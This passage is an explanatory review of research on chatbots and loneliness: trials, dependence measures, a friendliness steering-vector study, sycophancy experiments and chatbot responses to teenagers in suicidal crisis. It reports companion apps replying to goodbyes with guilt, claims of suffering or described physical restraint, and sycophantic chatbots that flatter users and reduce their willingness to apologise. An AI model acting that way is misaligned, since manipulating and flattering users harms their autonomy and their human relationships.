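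With about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so Sam may have helped a little. The result is still useful to a university choosing between Sam and introducing new students to each other, because the introductions cost very little.

### Comparing kinds of chatbot conversation

The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether the way people chat with a chatbot changes its psychosocial effects. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in all.

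The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and found no significant differences between the conditions on any of them. The version of the paper Fang and colleagues released in March 2025 reported some significant differences, including slightly more loneliness among people assigned to personal conversations. The current version does not report those effects, so older articles that quote them are out of date.

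Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because participants were randomly assigned how to chat but chose how much. Some may have chatted more because they were already miserable.

Since everyone in the trial had a chatbot, all nine kinds of conversation could have helped equally or done equal harm.

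### A month of personal conversations in France

The French trial mentioned earlier gives much better evidence about the effect of chatting itself, because half of its 12,365 participants had no chatbot task. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked the other half to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot for 28 days.

The instructions in the French *Questionnaire* let participants talk about their day, feelings, goals or worries for any length of time, using ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral or any similar tool. The researchers never saw the conversations. They asked people to mark off each day in a calendar or notebook and report the total at the end. They also offered a short video to anyone who had never used such a tool.

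People in the comparison group carried on as usual, which could include personal conversations with AI, and noted each day whether they had had one. Because both groups kept records, record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain the result.

After four weeks, the people told to chat with a chatbot every day were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov also reports that they spent less time with friends and family in person, even though they rated their conversations with AI as more pleasant than the comparison group did.

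The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), written before the trial began, gave reasons why talking to a chatbot might help or harm people. It might help them put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see other people. It might also encourage rumination (going over the same problems again and again) or replace human company. A chatbot that sided with the user in every argument could prolong a grievance.

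The results fit rumination and the loss of human company better than they fit the hopeful predictions. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes prolong rumination and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. That would explain how even a brief chat could lead to someone eating dinner alone. But the trial didn't test these explanations separately, and someone who feels low for any reason may turn down an invitation.

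People in the chatting group had to bring up something personal every day, and the comparison group did not. That alone may have made the chatting group lonelier, even without a chatbot. A woman who had been trying not to think about her strained marriage, for example, might also have felt lonelier after writing about it in a diary for 28 days. A third group, assigned to write privately about their lives for a few minutes a day, would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on one's problems.

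### How large an effect the French trial could detect

The researchers planned for 10,000 participants and expected a fifth to drop out, leaving 4,000 in each group. By the formula above, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than it would be in a small trial, but the effect on loneliness could be statistically clear and still be a small change in people's lives.

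An increase in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations can be small. On one of the loneliness measures, participants report how often they lack company, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer is scored from 1 to 3, so the total is between 3 and 9. If the standard deviation is about 2 points, the increase is 0.2 points, the same average change as if one participant in five had changed a single answer from "sometimes" to "often" and the rest had changed nothing.

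The wording of those three questions also changed slightly, from how people felt in general at the start to how they had felt over the past two weeks at the end. Both groups got both versions, so the change can't explain the difference between the groups. But it makes comparing one group's scores before and after risky, so "loneliness rose" is best read as "rose relative to the comparison group". Separately, people rated their loneliness over the past two weeks from 0 to 10, and the wording of that question stayed the same.

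The researchers compared everyone told to chat with everyone told to carry on as usual, including people who ignored the instructions. Dropping those people would have spoiled the random assignment, because people who stick to a daily task for a month tend to differ from people who don't.

The effect on people who actually changed their behavior is then larger than the average:

effect on those who changed = average effect ÷ difference in the share who chatted.

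If 70% of the chatting group and 20% of the comparison group had regular personal conversations with AI, the difference would be 50 percentage points. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations would then mean an effect of 0.10 for the people the instruction had persuaded to chat. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who ignored it. It also relies on people's own counts of the days they chatted, which may be too high if they wanted to look cooperative.

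### How researchers put limits on bias from dropout

Dropout can bias a trial just as it can bias a longitudinal study. If people in the chatting group who made new friends were too busy to finish, those who remained would be lonelier on average, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Fréget and colleagues planned to check for this bias with Lee bounds, a method that estimates how large the bias could be in the worst case.

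Suppose each group starts with 6,000 people, and 80% of the comparison group (4,800) but only 75% of the chatting group (4,500) answer the final survey. The comparison group then includes 300 people who presumably would have dropped out if the researchers had told them to chat. Nobody knows who they are, so the researchers calculate the difference in loneliness between the groups twice, once without the 300 loneliest people in the comparison group and once without the 300 least lonely. The true effect should lie between the two results, apart from ordinary sampling error.

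If loneliness follows a bell curve, removing 300 of 4,800 people from one end moves the group's average by about 0.13 standard deviations. The true effect behind an observed 0.10 could then be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.23, so dropout alone might explain the result. If the groups' response rates were 80% and 79%, the researchers would remove only 60 people, and the range would shrink to between about 0.07 and 0.13. The difference in dropout between the groups therefore matters much more than the total. In a pilot with 1,000 people, Fréget and colleagues found no difference in dropout, and the range would be narrow if the same was true of the full trial.

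The method assumes that the instruction to chat affects dropout in only one direction, for example that it makes some people drop out but never persuades anyone to stay. Its bounds also apply only to people who would have answered the final survey in either group. If the loneliest people would drop out of both, even very narrow bounds don't show how chatting affects them.

### What happens when people stop using AI

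In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

People who stopped using chatbots for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being and emotional state didn't change significantly. Zhao and colleagues say this matches other trials of similar length, including one that varied how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

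Most of these people were not using ChatGPT for company. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and 84.4% of participants said they used it most often for productivity. The researchers think AI may replace the small requests that bring people together. Without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of answers to an open question about their social lives mentioned turning to people for help or contact instead of AI. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

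The effect was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Perhaps people who have had an account for years have lost the habit of asking others. The most attached users may be missing from the trial, since participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

Dropout is a bigger worry, because about 86% of the two-week group finished the main part of the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money may explain the difference, since people who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn $5.71.

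A rough version of the Lee calculation removes 36 of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group, first from one end of the loneliness scale and then from the other. That moves the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations each way, so the true effect could be anything from a 0.35 drop in loneliness to a 0.15 rise. Allowing for how lonely people were at the start would narrow the range, though probably not enough to exclude zero.

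These are extreme cases, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out. That correction can only account for characteristics they measured. They also chose a sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times the effect they found. The trial supports the French result but doesn't settle the question.

### Why the trials disagree

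| Trial | People | What they had to do | Comparison | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Week-long experiment | Talk to a chatbot daily | Control group | Less lonely right after chatting |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Chat 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No significant overall effect on social life |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | Text a chatbot daily for two weeks | A one-sentence journal, or texting a student | No less lonely than with a journal; only texting a student helped |
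| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Use a chatbot for four weeks | Other kinds of chatbot conversation | No significant differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | Have a personal conversation daily for 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Stop using AI for 14 days | Stopping for one day | Less lonely |

The studies disagree largely because they asked about loneliness at different times. Suppose a widower rates his loneliness at 6 out of 10 most evenings, and a chat with ChatGPT brings it down to 5 until he goes to bed. De Freitas and colleagues would record the 5. The French researchers would ask him at the end of the month how lonely he had been over the past two weeks, and he might well say 6. If the chats had also made him a little less likely to call his daughter, he might say 7, even though the chatbot had comforted him every evening.

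The results also depend on the comparison group. Chatting with a bot looks good next to watching YouTube, which offers no conversation, and poor next to meeting a fellow student who might become a friend. But the choice of comparison doesn't explain the French result, because the comparison group there had no special activity to cheer them up and still ended the month less lonely than those who chatted.

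Differences between chatbots probably explain less. Li and colleagues built Sam to be as supportive as possible, and students who texted it were no less lonely than those who wrote one sentence a day. People in the French trial could choose any general-purpose chatbot. A therapy chatbot that gives people exercises to do between conversations might work differently, but none of these trials tested one.

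People who choose to talk to a chatbot may also benefit more than people who have to. A woman who opens ChatGPT at two in the morning because she can't stop thinking about an argument has picked a time when it may help and nobody else is awake. Participants in the French trial had to find something personal to discuss even on days when nothing was bothering them. The trial mainly shows what happens to people who would not otherwise have talked to a chatbot every day, and they may be the people least suited to it.

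Freely chosen use may still be harmful. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the people who chose to chat most had the worst outcomes, although they may have chatted more because they already felt worse. When Zhao and colleagues took away AI that people were already using by choice, loneliness fell slightly, but most of that use was practical.

To test whether choice matters, researchers could let half the participants choose between a chatbot and a journal, and randomly assign the other half to one or the other. They would need to ask the second half which they would have preferred. If people who chose the chatbot did better than people who were assigned to it and would have chosen it anyway, choice would matter.

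A few weeks of assigned daily chatting can also make people more willing to turn to a chatbot later, but it doesn't always create a habit. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that one group in its experiment became more comfortable seeking personal help and social support from AI. But in the study by Li and colleagues, students who had texted Sam were less likely to keep going than those who had texted a person.

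### What trials with adults can show about teenagers

These trials studied adults. The French trial required participants to be at least 18. The new students in the trial by Li and colleagues were the closest to teenagers in age, but many of them were living among strangers for the first time, while a fourteen-year-old usually lives with family and sees the same classmates every day.

Those differences could make a chatbot more or less harmful. For example, a French adult who feels less like company can eat alone, while a teenager may have to eat with their parents anyway. But that teenager might be more affected by a chatbot that always takes their side, because they have had less practice repairing friendships. De Freitas, whose results are the most favorable to chatbots, says the technology has risks. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups,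 including young men in their teens and twenties, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

The French result is therefore a good reason to study daily personal conversations among teenagers, but it doesn't justify a headline saying that chatbots make teenagers lonely. The short-term relief De Freitas and colleagues found also doesn't justify advertising a companion app to schools as a treatment for loneliness.

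Researchers have seen adults get lonelier, so a trial that told teenagers to confide in a chatbot every day would raise ethical problems. Asking teenagers who already use one to take a two-week break, with their own and their parents' consent, would be easier to justify. The researchers would have to make sure nobody lost their only source of support, and they should pay both groups the same for finishing.

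## How emotional dependence on a chatbot forms and how it is measured

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves. Some of these statements capture the need and distress that define dependence much more directly than others.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduces a questionnaire in which one item says that losing the AI would feel like losing an important person. Another item, which the researchers score in reverse, says that losing it would cause no distress at all. A respondent who agrees with both probably isn't reading carefully.

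Other items describe closeness more than need. The LLM-D12 scale separates dependence on a chatbot for tasks from "relationship dependency". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) lists the relationship items, which include "I share details about my private life with it" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A widow who chats with ChatGPT once a week could agree with both and hardly mind if the service went down for a week.

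Researchers also borrow measures from addiction research. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people rated statements about salience (how much the companion fills their thoughts), tolerance (needing more of it to get the same effect) and withdrawal (feeling bad without it).

The scale that Zhang and colleagues used with Character.AI users has one item of this sort, about feeling out of touch after a while without the chatbots. The researchers averaged it with six others, so someone could score high without ever feeling distressed. Their finding that heavy users tended to remain heavy users therefore doesn't show that those users were dependent.

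Questionnaires can also miss dependent people. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who were dependent on AI still disagreed, on average, with the items meant to detect dependence. They scored 2.5 out of 5 on "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", compared with 1 for those who weren't dependent. The item separated the groups, but counting only the people who agreed with it would have missed many of the dependent ones.

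Liking a chatbot, wanting it and being harmed by it are different things. Liking means enjoying the conversation, and wanting means feeling driven to start or continue one. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes long after they stop being enjoyable. Harm includes effects such as lost sleep or neglected friends. A survey item about whether chatbots are exciting measures liking, and the dependent and non-dependent young adults differed by only half a point on it.

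### A month without AI

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey asked children aged 9 to 17 whether it would be hard to stop using AI for a month. Zimmermann reports in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* that 80% of users said it would not be hard, but 42% of daily users said it would.

This is weak evidence of emotional dependence, because the question covered every use of AI. Most of these children used AI for homework. Of those, 16% had trouble starting or finishing their homework without it, rising to 28% among those who used it for homework every day. A child who relies on ChatGPT to plan essays would dread a month without it even if they had never talked to it about their feelings.

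Most of the children had not tried going a month without AI, so they were also guessing, and it may be easier or harder than they expect. Daily users of almost anything will say they would miss it more than occasional users would, so the gap between 20% and 42% is not surprising.

It would be better to ask only the children who discuss their feelings with AI whether they'd be upset if they couldn't do that for a month. Their answers would still be predictions, but they would be about emotional use of AI.

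### From a work email to a confidant

Suppose a nurse asks ChatGPT to make an email to her manager sound less angry. To explain the anger, she mentions that she has worked three weekends in a row and cried in the car afterwards. ChatGPT fixes the email and adds that anyone would be exhausted. She feels a little better. The next week, after another bad shift, she has no email to write but opens ChatGPT to talk about how she feels.

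Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from AI usually starts with a disclosure during a routine task. They compare it to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one of them says something personal. A warm reply brings relief, and the relief changes what the person expects from the chatbot, so they are more likely to turn to it first next time.

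A colleague would sooner or later be busy, tired or on vacation, and the nurse would have to call someone else. Shi and colleagues think the habit becomes stronger with ChatGPT than it would with a person because ChatGPT is never unavailable for these reasons.

Some evidence supports the idea that people come to AI companionship through ordinary chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose chatbots were far more common for these purposes than companion apps, at 68% versus 5%. These figures don't show how the use began, however, and many people may have deliberately gone to ChatGPT for comfort.

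Shi and colleagues return to the four-week trial by Fang's team for the second half of the argument. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics every day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with open-ended conversations, and negligible with non-personal topics. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so what people talked about seems to have mattered more than merely using it.

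But the trial found no significant differences between the same groups in emotional dependence. People can come to prefer something without needing it, and what they say they prefer may not match what they do when they are upset. The researchers also told participants what to talk about, so they didn't arrive at those topics on their own.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Going back to a chatbot for comfort isn't a problem in itself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "emotional reliance" for turning to an AI for support, and "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The paper doesn't set a limit on the amount of reliance, because that would mean deciding how much comfort from an AI is too much.

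By this definition, the nurse could talk to ChatGPT after every shift without being dependent on it. She would count as dependent if she couldn't sleep until she had told it about her day, had stopped calling her sister because ChatGPT was easier, or let it decide whether she should leave her husband.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such behavior in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding purely role-play conversations. At least one sign appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). A single sign is thus a poor guide to harm, and the researchers recommend watching for signs that recur and combine.

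The transcripts may hide some of the harm. Someone who has stopped seeing friends has no particular reason to tell Replika. Many of the chat histories were also hardly long enough for a habit to form, let alone become compulsive. Among the 63 people in the wider dataset whose histories had usable dates, half had histories that spanned about two and a half hours or less.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for six signs of behavioral addiction. These were the three borrowed signs above plus using the companion to change one's mood, conflict with the rest of life, and failed attempts to quit. One user wrote, "I am really anxious every time I'm not online, missing my AI boyfriend".

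AI romantic partners were associated with mood change (38%) and strong attachment (15%). More surprisingly, disruption to people's lives was especially common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). An AI coach that is always available may take up more of a person's day. But the researchers counted damage to personal goals as disruption, and people who use an AI coach presumably write about their goals more than people with an AI romantic partner do.

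Mood change is also a questionable sign of addiction to a companion chatbot, because people who seek emotional support want to feel better, and many get the same effect from music. The signs came from interpreting posts, without clinical assessment, so they show what users complain about rather than how many are addicted.

### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues directly tested whether a chatbot that acts more like a friend makes people more attached to it. To vary its behavior in small, reliable steps, they changed the numbers inside the model while it was writing.

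A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the direction that represents relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose. The model behaves as usual when λ is 0, becomes friendlier when λ is positive, and becomes colder when λ is negative.

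To find v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 training and test examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The training looked for a v that increased this quantity:

log(P₁ with v ÷ P₁ without v) − log(P₂ with v ÷ P₂ without v)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the friendly and distant replies. If adding v doubles the chance of "I was hoping you'd come back" and halves the chance of "How may I assist you?", the quantity is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. The researchers also trained v to have the opposite effect when subtracted. The training did not change the model itself, Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B.

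Kirk and colleagues steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, because users can override a chatbot's instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user, while at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median score for models released in 2025 was about 0.28.

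In the main trial, 1,996 British adults had at least one conversation with the chatbot. The planned schedule was 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% reached the end, and dropout did not differ between groups, so it is much less of a worry here than in several of the trials above.

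The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones. Except for health, the effects are in points on a scale or converted to a 0-to-100 scale.

| Measure | Effect of friendliness | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit faded |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Difference grew |
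| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for starting level |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | No discernible effect |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations | No discernible effect |

People liked the friendly chatbot less as the weeks went by, while those with a cold one came to like it more. Yet the friendly one still left people sadder when the week's conversations ended, so how much they wanted the chatbot had started to diverge from how much they liked it. People in every group also felt less understood as the month went on, and more steeply so with the friendlier models. In human friendships the excitement usually fades too, but the sense of being understood tends to grow.

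The health results are fairly precise. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a friendly chatbot is unlikely to have been much better or worse for people than a cold one over four weeks. This comparison can't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the personal group had not changed. People discussing personal matters may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, but participants were not randomly assigned to the separate group.

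Appeal and attachment both peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5. People found the chatbot less attractive at 1, perhaps because its claims to a life of its own put them off. Choosing the most likable personality would bring a developer close to the one that creates the most attachment, and the typical 2025 model was already close to it.

At the end, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or simply finish. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had chatted only once. This looks like attachment, though some participants were probably just being polite, since goodbyes were also common with the coldest chatbot.

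Kirk and colleagues also report that 23.0% of people showed signs of dependence forming, meaning that their sadness at the end of each week rose while their liking fell. Changes of any size counted, and average sadness rose in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so the figure does not show that nearly a quarter became dependent.

The difference between groups is more informative, because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people given a friendly chatbot, one more showed the pattern than among the same number given a cold one. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a friendly chatbot, one more showed it than among the same number who discussed politics with a cold one.

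The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. People may have become attached to the flattery as much as to the friendliness, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

### What flattery does to other relationships

Experiments that vary only flattery suggest that flattery draws people back. In one by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things, and rated their likelihood of using the chatbot for similar questions 13% higher.

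However, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may have disliked being told off more than they enjoyed being flattered.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by using a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans were assigned a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

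By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a difference of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The chatbot created this feeling even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

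They were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

A shorter experiment suggests how this might start. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort, and they felt they had already talked about it enough. If ChatGPT has agreed with the nurse that her manager is impossible, she may not call her sister, who might have asked what the nurse had said to the manager beforehand.

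In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one tended to say its advice was more objective.

These findings show a shift in where people would go for advice, but not that they became distressed without the chatbot. That shift is an earlier step on the nurse's path, and most people may go no further.

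### Apps that make it harder to say goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

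| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers report an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation. Flourish's rate was zero, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. That zero matters more than the average because it shows that an app can offer company without doing this.

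About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also say. Others were harder to excuse: about 21% implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, and 13% described holding the user back, for example by grabbing their arm.

To test whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. When Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie said she wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds, an increase of 82 seconds, and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement seems to come from the number of messages rather than the time people stayed.

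People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75.4% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" after Jessie begged them to stay.

Spending an extra minute and a half with an unfamiliar chatbot does not amount to dependence. The tactic could even drive users away, since people in a final experiment were more inclined to quit an app that used it. But the most involved users are also the most exposed to it. Only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of real chats contained a goodbye, and the share rose above half in some of the longest.

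De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that attached users may stay to look after the companion as well as to be comforted by it. In the experiment with Jessie, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but they had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same Replika every night for two years might find it much harder to ignore "Please don't leave, I need you!", but nobody seems to have tested this.

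### Why heavy use is not the same as harm

Many people who use AI companions object to research that treats their attachment as a symptom. Sara Megan Kay, who has had a Replika husband named Jack since 2021, told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid," and said that most people who choose AI for companionship know what they are getting into.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed survey answers from 467 adults who used AI socially, for about five and a half hours a week on average. They found five groups, ranging from people who saw the AI mainly as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but closeness had little to do with how lonely they were. Practical usefulness and personal connection also went together. People could feel very close to an AI without believing it had a mind.

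In the survey, the most attached group was neither clearly lonelier nor clearly less lonely than the others. This may suggest that deep attachment does not usually cause serious damage or cure loneliness, but participants answered only once, and the two effects could be cancelling each other out.

Some evidence of benefit goes beyond users' own reports of feeling cared for. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university by the end than students who weren't given one. None of the longer trials of ordinary chatting produced results this good, perhaps because of the app's purpose.

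Users' satisfaction can't show whether a relationship like Kay's is harmful, because someone who has become dependent will probably also say that the chatbot comforts them, and may value it more because they have stopped calling anyone else. A researcher would need to know what the relationship has replaced. If the user used to spend those evenings alone watching television, five hours a week with a chatbot may do no harm.

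### Grief when a chatbot changes

When companies change or withdraw a chatbot that people are attached to, the response shows how users react to a real loss. In 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, and many users felt their companion had turned into someone else. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and a researcher who analyzed 1,482 of their posts found that they grieved as people do for a dead friend. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again.

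The reprieve lasted about six months. According to the Guardian, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day. Users had two weeks to prepare. Some moved their companion's memories and quirks to other models, such as Claude, but said it wasn't the same.

De Freitas summarizes a study that compared Reddit posts before and after the Replika change and the switch to GPT-5. Both led to more negative posts, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as though the companion were completely gone. With both products, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

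In the same project, Replika users said they would mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. They felt closer to it than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. So the people who campaigned for GPT-4o were probably unusual among ChatGPT users, as OpenAI's estimate of attachment also suggests.

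Mourning a chatbot is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't necessarily show dependence, since people also mourn dogs they didn't depend on to get through the day. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping as well as grief, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Problems like these that last for months, or an inability to calm down without finding a replacement, would suggest dependence much more strongly than a sad post on the day of the shutdown.

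How a chatbot ends may affect how badly people take it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships, so users get no closure. Two weeks' notice at least gave GPT-4o's users time to say goodbye, which most had not had the previous August.

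## How chatbots respond to users in crisis

Suppose a sixteen-year-old has been chatting with ChatGPT about music for two hours. Then he writes that he has given away his guitar because he won't be needing it. To respond safely, the chatbot should treat this as a possible warning sign and ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide. It should take his distress seriously without agreeing that his situation is hopeless, and refuse any request for information he could use to hurt himself. It should also help him reach a person, such as a parent or a counselor at 988, the American crisis line that anyone can call or text.

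Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, turned similar steps into a scoring guide with five parts: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and respecting the limits of AI. The worst lapse in each part determines the rating for that part. A chatbot that gives the boy the right crisis number but also discourages him from telling his mother gets the lowest rating for guiding him to human care.

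### Recognizing indirect signs

Chatbots have become much better at responding to plain statements about suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that chatbots still do worse when the signs are indirect, ambiguous or spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk about suicide.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, *SAFE-Teen*, with 32,555 simulated conversations across 18 models, including recent versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Another model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 106 situations written by clinicians, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the replies against 22 criteria. When the simulated teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond to the risk in 52% of cases.

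In half of the conversations, a hidden instruction told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. This cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9% and the rate of failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots missed hints of suicide just as often with the instruction, and they still failed to respond to self-harm in about three-quarters of cases. The instruction worked best on behavior it explicitly discouraged and helped little when the chatbot hadn't detected the danger.

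Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could try to see where they failed. At the start of conversations, these models treated a warning sign as a safety concern in their reasoning 69% of the time. In almost all the other cases, they mentioned the detail without connecting it to any risk.

Recognizing the risk wasn't enough on its own. Replies failed in 66% of cases where the reasoning missed the risk, 58% where it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, and 14% where it did both. The cases in the last group may also have been easier.

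### Refusing harmful requests without shutting the person out

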